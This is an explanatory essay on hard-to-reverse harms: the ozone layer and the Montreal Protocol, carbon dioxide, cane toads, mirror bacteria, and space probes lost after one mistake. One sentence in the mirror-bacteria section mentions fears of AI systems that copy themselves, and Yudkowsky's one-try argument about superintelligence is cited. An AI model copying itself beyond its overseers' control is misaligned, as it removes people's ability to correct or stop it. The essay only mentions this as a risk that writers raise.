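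NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. Its software flagged any reading under 180 units as a probable error but kept the data, contrary to a popular story that NASA's computers threw the low readings away. NASA now lists the lowest readings as 173 units for 1982 and 154 for 1983. When NASA scientists examined the flagged data in 1984, they compared it with ground measurements from the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal ozone. They were still trying to resolve the conflict when the British paper appeared. Their satellite maps then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent.

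NASA's researchers had the better instrument but were not the first to raise the alarm. Their rule for catching faulty readings was sensible, but it slowed them down when the atmosphere changed in an unprecedented way.

Scientists still had to establish what caused the hole, and some thought shifting winds or solar activity might explain it. In August and September 1987, a NASA aircraft flew from southern Chile into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide and ozone. Where chlorine monoxide rose sharply, ozone fell in almost a mirror image, which was very strong evidence for the chlorine explanation.

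### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before NASA announced those results. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments had accepted real costs to prevent a danger nobody had yet proved. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed, and every other country has since joined.

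The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of halons, bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. In a 1996 analysis in *Nature*, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated that under these terms alone, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would have doubled by 2100.

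Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries stopped production in 2010. The negotiators had made this easier by letting a large majority of members speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, which bound every member without each having to ratify the change. The treaty is a good example of the kind of decision Collingridge recommended, one that people can revise easily as they learn more.

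In London, the treaty's members also created the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for the change. China and India, where many people were about to buy their first refrigerators, had refused to join without such help. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The Secretariat also reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

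### Why governments could agree

Negotiators needed to change the behaviour of only a few firms. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and companies in the United States and western Europe made most of the rest. In March 1988, shortly after an international panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont could say this because it expected to sell the substitutes. It had cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and by 1986 it was telling officials that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Regulation created that market, which suggests that a lack of substitutes is sometimes as much a result of weak rules as a reason for them.

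The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop buying CFCs from these countries, and later stopped selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. A country that hoped to profit by continuing to make CFCs would have had few customers. Once most large economies had joined, the others had a commercial reason to join too.

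Self-interest may have mattered even more. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that the US government expected the treaty to cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the expected benefits were about $1.4 trillion. The sums depend on how one values a life and the distant future, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that this hardly affects the conclusion that the treaty was worthwhile for the US. Few global problems have such a favourable balance of costs and benefits. The balance is less favourable for cutting carbon dioxide, because almost every use of fossil fuel emits it.

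Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs. Others, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks, HFC emissions in 2024 warmed the climate more than those of all ozone-depleting substances together. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in Kigali in 2016. The WMO counts 164 ratifications of that amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

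### Illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was making it in secret, probably in eastern Asia.

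Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its undercover investigators they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because no monitoring station was close enough to other possible sources.

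China's government inspected factories, seized illegal CFC-11 and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year.

The illegal CFC production did little damage because it lasted only a few years. WMO and UNEP estimated in their 2022 assessment that it would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about a year. But foam releases its CFCs slowly, and nobody knows how much of the illegal gas is still inside buildings. The delay could grow by a few years if the quantity is large, Montzka said in a January 2023 report reproduced in the South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

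The case is an encouraging example of enforcement, but the enforcement depended on measurements that anyone could make from a distance. A factory cannot hide a gas that spreads around the world and has almost no natural source. Even so, discovering the emissions took about six years.

### How fast the ozone layer is recovering

The CFCs already in the air will take a long time to disappear even with no new emissions. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 52 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/52). About half remains after 36 years and 15% after a century. CFC-12 lasts roughly twice as long, so half of it remains after about 71 years.

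Continuing leaks from old refrigerators and foam have slowed the decline in CFC concentrations. CFC-11 peaked in about 1994. With no further emissions, it would have fallen by about 44% over the next thirty years, but it fell by about a fifth. People could have recovered and destroyed more of the gas in old products, but much of it is in walls and landfills, where recovery would be very expensive.

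The total amount of chlorine and bromine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to Montzka in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

WMO and UNEP publish a full scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition is coming out in parts, with an executive summary first and the full report due at the end of the year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 edition expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In November 2026, NASA projected that Antarctic ozone would recover in the 2070s. A return to 1980 levels is a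 slightly lenient standard for recovery, because CFCs had been building up for decades by then.

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. In 2025 it averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it averaged about 25 million, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference mainly to weather. Atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September 2026, so the cold air covered a larger area. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

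Because weather has such a large effect on the ozone hole, researchers had to work out whether the treaty had caused the smaller holes. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues tested this in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). They used climate models to predict the heights and months at which ozone should increase if ozone-depleting substances declined. They looked for this pattern in satellite measurements since 2005 and compared it with the patterns that random weather produces in the models. By 2018, the measurements matched the predicted pattern too closely for weather to be a likely explanation, with 95% confidence.

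However, Hannah Kessenich and colleagues reported in 2023 that October ozone in the middle of the hole had fallen by 26% since 2004. They left out 2002 and 2019, when unusual warming made the hole very small, and critics objected that this exaggerated the decline. Their finding is compatible in principle with falling chlorine levels, because a run of cold, stable springs can make ozone losses worse even as chlorine falls. The evidence that chlorine is falling is also much stronger than evidence from a few seasons of ozone measurements.

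The treaty still allows companies to make ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. This production is growing. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research that found rising emissions from it, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's global recovery by up to a decade. Governments postponed a decision on the matter in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

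The WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. Without more stations, a future illegal factory could be harder to find than the previous one was.

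People harmed by the extra ultraviolet light will not recover when the ozone layer does, and skin cancer can take decades to appear after exposure. Slaper and colleagues estimated that even under the stricter Copenhagen rules, the increase in skin cancer rates from ozone loss would peak at almost 10% around 2060. They assumed that people would spend as much time in the sun as before, so better sun protection could reduce the increase. Ozone loss is still easier to reverse than the harm from leaded petrol, because sunlight makes new ozone every day and people only have to stop destroying it.

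### How much of this was luck?

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that CFC production grew by 3% a year from 1974. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe losses near the poles lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed within about five years, because the air there had become cold enough for reactions like those in the Antarctic clouds. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

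Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that without the treaty, ultraviolet damage to plants would have left enough extra carbon dioxide in the air to warm the world by another 0.5 to 1 °C by 2100. This estimate is less certain than those of ozone loss, because few experiments have tested plants under such intense ultraviolet light.

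Governments would surely have acted before two-thirds of the ozone had gone, so Newman's simulation is not a forecast of what people would have done. But they could not have reversed the damage quickly. If they had waited until the losses were obvious over Europe and North America, those losses would have lasted for decades, because half the CFC-11 would still have been in the air 36 years after the last emissions.

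The time available to act depended on industry happening to use chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, asked in his Nobel lecture what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is about a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in stable compounds that don't harm ozone. The equivalent bromine compounds break apart much more easily, so bromine can destroy a lot of ozone without polar clouds or extreme cold.

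Crutzen thought the result would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Before 1974, nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to the stratosphere, so he concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky".

The danger was a little more remote than this may suggest. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so it was not just luck that manufacturers preferred CFCs. But they did not choose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and they did sell some bromine compounds, including a halon used both in fire extinguishers and as a refrigerant for very low temperatures. If bromine had been cheaper than chlorine, nothing known in 1930 would have given Midgley a reason to avoid it.

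Even in Crutzen's scenario, people could eventually have found the cause and stopped production. But by then the damage would have reached every inhabited part of the world, and they would not have had the decade of research that followed Molina and Rowland's prediction.

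## Harms that outlast the decision to stop: carbon dioxide, cane toads and mirror bacteria

People eventually withdrew thalidomide, leaded petrol and CFCs from general use, so these examples alone make technological failures look too easy to reverse. Governments have known about the danger of carbon dioxide for decades, yet emissions are still close to their highest level ever. Australians released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles, and the toads have kept spreading without further help. Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, but a group of biologists, including some who once hoped to make them, now argues that the harm from a release might be irreversible.

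### Carbon dioxide: noticed but not stopped

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. In November 1965, science advisers to US President Lyndon Johnson warned that the extra carbon dioxide in the air might measurably change the climate by 2000. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the world by about 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The foreword to its report cautioned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

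The climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee in June 1988 that global warming had begun. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its first report in 1990. In 1992, more than 150 governments signed a treaty that aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement kept rising, from about 11 billion tonnes in 1965 to 23 billion in 1990. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. This small fall is uncertain, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the projected fall is due to the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. Deforestation,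 peat fires and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, a record. Growth in total emissions has slowed, however, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025.

Governments had a much easier task with CFCs because only a small number of chemical companies made them. The supply of fossil fuel is also fairly concentrated, and the Carbon Majors database traces about half of the emissions in 2023 to 36 companies. But many of those companies belong to states that depend on the revenue, and an enormous number of engines, boilers and power stations burn the fuel. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, and India's are likely to grow by 4.4% this year.

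The substitutes for fossil fuels are good but incomplete. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. This slows the growth of emissions but has not yet reduced them much, and emissions from steel, cement and long-distance flights remain hard to cut.

Cost was the other great difference. Sunstein's estimates for the Montreal Protocol showed huge benefits to the United States. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, he cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the country and only $12 billion in benefits. That estimate is old and covers one rather weak treaty, and solar panels have become far cheaper since, but it helps explain why the United States never ratified Kyoto. Industrial economies already ran on fossil fuel by the time Johnson's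 advisers wrote their warning, so it was well entrenched before anyone in government had heard of the problem.

### What happens after emissions end

In *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) modelled what would happen if emissions rose for some decades and then suddenly stopped. They found that temperatures would not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years.

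While people are emitting carbon dioxide, about half of it stays in the air and the rest goes into the ocean, plants and soil. After emissions end, the ocean continues to absorb the gas until about 20% of the total remains in the air. The long-term increase in concentration is therefore a fixed share of the increase at the peak:

- long-term increase ÷ peak increase ≈ 20% ÷ 50% = 40%

The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation. If it peaked at 800, it would still be near 500 a thousand years later, with about 40% of the increase remaining. The expected level for 2026 is 427.7 parts per million, and if the same share of that increase remained, the long-term level would be about 340.

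The air temperature stays roughly constant as the carbon dioxide concentration falls, because the ocean takes up heat as well as carbon dioxide. This heat uptake holds down the air temperature while the planet warms, but it weakens as the deep ocean gradually warms. The loss of this cooling effect roughly cancels the cooling from having less carbon dioxide in the air.

The effects on water would last just as long. Solomon and colleagues estimated that a peak of 450 parts per million would permanently reduce dry-season rainfall by about 8 to 10% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. That is similar to the drop of about 10% during the American "dust bowl" of the 1930s, which lasted only one or two decades. They also expected the expansion of warming seawater alone to raise sea levels by at least 0.4 to 1 metre if the concentration passed 600 parts per million this century.

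Later models give broadly similar results for temperature. In a 2020 comparison led by Andrew MacDougall, the temperature fifty years after emissions ended was on average almost unchanged, although individual models showed some cooling or further warming. So stopping emissions works in a limited sense, because the air stops getting much warmer and every tonne of carbon that people leave in the ground lowers the final temperature.

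### Taking carbon dioxide back out

Solomon and colleagues defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000, and did not consider removing carbon dioxide from the air. People can remove it, but the IPCC's estimates imply that cooling the world by 0.1 °C would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes.

New forests already absorb carbon dioxide equal to about half of the 3.8 billion tonnes that permanent deforestation emits each year. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the gas from the air, currently offset about 2.2 million tonnes a year, or less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. At that rate, cooling the world by 0.1 °C would take about 100,000 years. Even if the price fell to $100 a tonne, far below what filtering air costs today, that much cooling would cost $22 trillion.

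The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN Secretary-General, warned in November 2025 that relying too much on carbon dioxide removal could create a false sense of security. Removal would not quickly lower sea levels or restore a lost ice sheet. Most of the warming is irreversible at present because removal costs too much, but cheaper methods could change that.

### Cane toads: stopped but still spreading

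In the 1930s, beetle grubs were eating sugar cane roots in Queensland. Growers had good reason to look for an animal that would eat the beetles, because an introduced moth had recently destroyed most of the prickly pear, a foreign cactus that had overrun large parts of eastern Australia. In June 1935 the entomologist Reginald Mungomery brought roughly 100 cane toads from Hawaii. He bred them, and in August his colleagues released about 2,400 young toads near Cairns.

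Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government briefly banned further releases, then lifted the ban in 1936 under pressure from the sugar industry. By March 1937, about 62,000 young toads had been released in the Queensland countryside. They did little to protect the cane because the grubs live underground and the adult beetles spend much of their time out of a toad's reach.

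A female cane toad can lay many thousands of eggs at once. The toads now occupy more than a million square kilometres, from northern New South Wales through Queensland and the Northern Territory into Western Australia, which they reached in 2009. The usual estimate of their number, about 200 million, is little more than a guess. They have also become faster. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that the edge of their range had advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the first decades and more than 50 a year by the time of the study. The toads that arrived first in a new area had longer legs than those that followed.

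Cane toads are poisonous at every stage of life, and Australian predators had never met such an animal. Populations of large monitor lizards and northern quolls, which are small spotted marsupial carnivores, collapsed in many places after the toads arrived. Biologists know of no native species that the toads have wiped out, and several birds and the native water rat have adapted by learning to eat only the toads' less poisonous parts.

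### Attempts to control the toads

Volunteers catch toads by hand and in traps. This can reduce numbers around a town or a pond, but the toads return when the work stops. Fencing them away from farm dams works better in dry country, because toads die quickly without water. Researchers have proposed extending this approach across a narrow dry strip of the Western Australian coast to keep the toads out of the Pilbara.

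CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spent years looking for a disease that would control cane toads. In the early 1990s its scientists found viruses in Venezuela that killed the toads, but the viruses also killed Australian frogs. CSIRO later tried to engineer a virus that would stop toad tadpoles from becoming adults, but gave up in 2008.

Other biologists have tried to protect the predators. They feed quolls toad meat containing a drug that causes nausea, or release very small toads ahead of the invasion for lizards to eat. The predators become ill and avoid toads afterwards. Both methods have helped some animals survive in field trials, but neither removes any toads.

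Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney have more recently used gene editing to make tadpoles that never develop into toads. Cane toad tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species, so a pond stocked with these permanent tadpoles might produce few new toads. The tadpoles cannot breed, so anyone who regretted using them could stop stocking the ponds. This makes them a forgiving technology in Collingridge's sense, but it also makes them unlikely to clear a continent of toads. A gene drive, an edit that spreads through a population over generations, might reach far more toads. But it could also spread to the cane toad's native range in the Americas, and then nobody could easily remove it.

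### Where eradication has worked

People have eradicated introduced animals in other places. Suppose a population multiplies by λ each year when left alone, and people kill a fraction *k* of it. The population shrinks only if:

- λ(1 − *k*) < 1, or equivalently *k* > 1 − 1/λ

To eradicate an invasive animal population, people have to kill more than half of it each year if it would otherwise double annually, and more than 90% if it would grow tenfold. They also have to keep going when the last few animals are hard to find, and prevent new ones from arriving.

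Invasive species are easier to remove from islands. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait to kill rats on the Atlantic island of South Georgia, and surveyors confirmed in 2018 that the rats were gone. Glaciers divided the island into zones that rats could not move between, so the team could clear one zone at a time. Conservationists have even removed cane toads from Nonsuch Island, a small nature reserve in Bermuda.

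Eradicating a species from a mainland has usually required some weakness in the species. The African mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* reached Brazil around 1930 and caused severe malaria epidemics. It bred mostly in sunlit pools close to houses, which several thousand workers could find and treat, and they had eliminated it by the end of 1940. The screwworm, an American fly whose maggots eat living flesh, appeared in Libya in 1988. Female screwworms usually mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male leave no offspring. An international programme released more than a billion sterile males and had eradicated the fly from Libya by 1992.

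Early detection can help almost as much as geography in removing an invasive species. Around 2010, cane toads were breeding in an industrial part of southern Sydney, hundreds of kilometres from the main population, and a local campaign removed them within a few years. The toads released in Queensland in 1935 were probably just as vulnerable at first, but the people best placed to remove them were introducing them deliberately.

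### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed units in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop such organisms in the next 10 to 30 years.

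In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against ever creating mirror bacteria. Several of them had considered it a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries to the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, whether a person, an animal or a plant.

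The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not affect them either. Mirror bacteria could therefore persist in soil and water, infect people repeatedly, and evolve as they spread. Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. They add that even a mirror bacterium with a much narrower host range could do irreversible harm.

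The scientists considered whether people could fight mirror bacteria with tailored antibiotics, resistant crops or mirror versions of the viruses that infect bacteria. These might protect some patients and fields, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop the spread. The scientists also doubted that laboratory safeguards would suffice. A bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient might evolve to do without it, someone could deliberately remove the restriction, and accidents happen even at the most secure laboratories.

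Other scientists question several steps of this argument. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says in MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this but think a lack of predators might make up for it. The modelling also applies more directly to soil and water than to the inside of an animal, where mirror bacteria may meet few competitors.

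The evidence on immunity is unsettled too. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that it is less certain the bacteria would evade immune systems. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones occur with different handedness in different species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants researchers to test whether mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, which they could do without building a mirror organism.

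### What people have decided about mirror life

Several American funders have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror life, although the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project on synthetic mirror cells as recently as 2019. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. Ireland reported that no moratorium was in place as of February 2026, though the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was trying to make mirror bacteria.

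In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. But in July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the first signatory of the *Science* article, wants a treaty banning mirror cells, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*.

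*Mirror Life*, from the American research institute RAND, argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear cannot work here. A RAND strategy from July, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, explains that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which defence becomes impossible. The strategy urges the United States to work with China in particular, because a ban limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

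A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice unusually little, because no industry depends on them and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. The technology is at the early stage when Collingridge thought control was easy but knowledge was lacking, though scientists have at least identified a plausible danger in time. But every capable laboratory would have to comply for as long as the danger remains, whereas the ozone layer could withstand a few secret CFC factories.

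### Self-reproduction and the second chance

The damage from lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide depends on how much of them people release. If people release half as much, they do roughly half as much further damage, so even a late or partial response is worth having. The size of the first release matters far less when the harmful thing reproduces. A population that starts with *N*₀ individuals and grows at a steady rate *r* reaches *N* individuals after a time *t*:

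- *t* = ln(*N*/*N*₀) ÷ *r*

Releasing a tenth as many individuals gains only ln(10)/*r* of extra time. That is about three years and four months for a population that doubles every year, and a little over three days for one that doubles every day.

Self-reproduction also makes stopping the harm and repairing it the same task. People could stop selling thalidomide and then spend decades helping the survivors, but they cannot stop the harm from cane toads without removing the toads. If a few are left behind, they may breed and the removal may have to start again.

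Some self-reproducing harms have been ended. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after the virus had killed people for many centuries. Smallpox infected only humans and caused an easily recognized rash, and a single vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. The mirror bacteria that Adamala and colleagues fear would infect many species and could also live in soil and water, where nobody could find them all.

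Cane toads harmed quolls, but people survived to learn from the mistake. Biologists now test what else a proposed control animal will eat before they release it, and Australia has introduced other species for pest control without a comparable disaster. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would kill the people who might have learned from the mistake, and some writers fear the same of AI systems that copy themselves.

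## Projects that allowed one try: space probes and the Maginot Line

A project can allow only one try even if it involves nothing that reproduces. Nobody can reach a probe on its way to Mars to repair it, and a country that loses a war for its survival cannot fight it again with a better plan. In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about superintelligence, used two lost Mars probes and the French defeat of 1940 to explain what it means to have only one try.

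On Yudkowsky's account, a project allows one try if a bad enough failure would rule out another, even though people may recover from smaller errors along the way. A shoe company can test many designs, but it usually can't try again if it goes out of business. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from tests and earlier projects, but he expects that with superintelligence they will not learn enough. Others dispute this. His three examples failed for rather different reasons, and Voyager 1 and Apollo 11 succeeded despite some of the same difficulties.

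### Viking 1 loses its means of repair

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission planned to last about 90 days, and six years later it was still sending back pictures and weather readings. Engineers could correct some faults by radio, because the lander's computer accepted new instructions from Earth.

By 1982, controllers had only one way left to reach the Viking lander. One of its two command receivers had failed. The other could use only the high-gain antenna, a dish that had to point at Earth (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*). A second antenna could pick up commands from a much wider range of directions, but it was connected to the failed receiver. Receiving any command therefore depended on a stored program that pointed the dish at Earth.

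In January 1982 the engineers prepared for the loss of the last receiver by sending the lander a program that would make it transmit unprompted if it received nothing for about two months. But this backup relied on the same dish and the same pointing program, so it did not protect the mission against a badly aimed antenna.

Three of the lander's four batteries were also losing capacity. After consulting specialists, the engineers decided to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. They transmitted the change on 19 November 1982. The new battery data overwrote the pointing data in the computer's memory, so the lander used battery settings to aim its dish and turned it away from Earth.

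The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. They found the real mistake about a week later, and used an old simulation of the lander to work out that the dish would now face Earth only by chance, on particular days. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, eight times the power of a routine session that September, hoping that a strong signal would get through from the side. They also wrote software to send commands faster, and sent 312 in one session. But three times in December they left out a required sequence of bits, which made the commands useless. They ended the mission in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced a last plan to listen on 5 May for the automatic transmission, but the lander never made contact again.

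Yudkowsky wrongly dates the update to 11 November and wrongly has the antenna pointing at an orbiter that controllers had switched off in 1980. Neither detail affects his argument that the ability to send corrections doesn't help when the fault is in the equipment that receives them. A more serious objection is that engineers made the mistake on Earth, where a check of the memory addresses would have caught it. The loss was therefore avoidable, but the engineers still could not undo the mistake once they had sent it.

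A simple calculation shows how much such faults matter. Let *f* be the chance of a serious fault, *s* the share of serious faults that also disable the means of repair, and *r* the chance that a repair fails when the means of repair still works. The chance of losing the probe is:

- *f* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*]

Suppose a probe has a 10% chance of a serious fault and repairs fail 5% of the time. If no fault can disable the means of repair, the chance of losing the probe is 0.5%. If one serious fault in five disables the means of repair, the chance rises to 2.4%. Better repair work could not bring it below 2%, so the engineers would reduce the risk more by adding a second, independent way to reach the probe.

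### The Voyager probes keep theirs

Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and is now the most distant human-made object. In November 2023 it began sending a repeating pattern with no usable data. The fault was in the computer that packages readings for transmission. The probe still received commands, and its antenna still pointed at Earth.

In March 2024 engineers sent a command that made the faulty computer return a copy of its memory. They traced the problem to a single chip, which had corrupted about 3% of that memory. They couldn't replace the chip, and no other part of the memory had enough free space for all the affected code. So they split the code into pieces, stored these in different places and corrected the references between them. A signal took about 22.5 hours to travel each way. In April the probe began reporting on its condition again, and by June all four of its working instruments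 were returning data.

The engineers repaired Voyager 1 with great skill, but they were also lucky that it could still receive commands. Its twin, Voyager 2, came closer to being lost the way Viking was. In July 2023 controllers sent it a mistaken command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. They reached it about two weeks later with a powerful signal from Australia. If that had failed, Voyager 2 would have automatically re-aimed its antenna in October. Viking's engineers had no comparable backup, because its automatic program depended on the pointing data they had destroyed.

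### Mars Observer and the missing test

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to arrive, the probe switched off its transmitter as planned and began to pressurise its fuel tanks. The controllers wanted the transmitter off for ten minutes because they feared the shock of opening the valves might damage it, but they never heard from the probe again.

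The engine burned two liquids that ignite on contact, a fuel and an oxidiser. Helium gas was supposed to push each from its own tank into the engine, while one-way valves kept the oxidiser from flowing back up the helium pipes. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) thought the most probable explanation was that some oxidiser had seeped back through these valves during the eleven-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes. When the helium began to flow, it would have driven this oxidiser into a pipe containing fuel. The two would have ignited and burst the pipe. (Yudkowsky places the explosion at the restart of the engine, which was due 68 hours later.)

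Helium and fuel escaping from the burst pipe would then have set the probe spinning. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* explains that a fast spin would have put the onboard computer into an emergency mode, which would have cancelled the stored command to switch the transmitter back on.

A very small amount of oxidiser could have done this. The board estimated that one or two grams might have seeped through the valves even if they worked normally. It calculated that burning fuel with about 0.02 grams of oxidiser could release enough heat to remove nearly all the strength from a centimetre of the titanium pipe.

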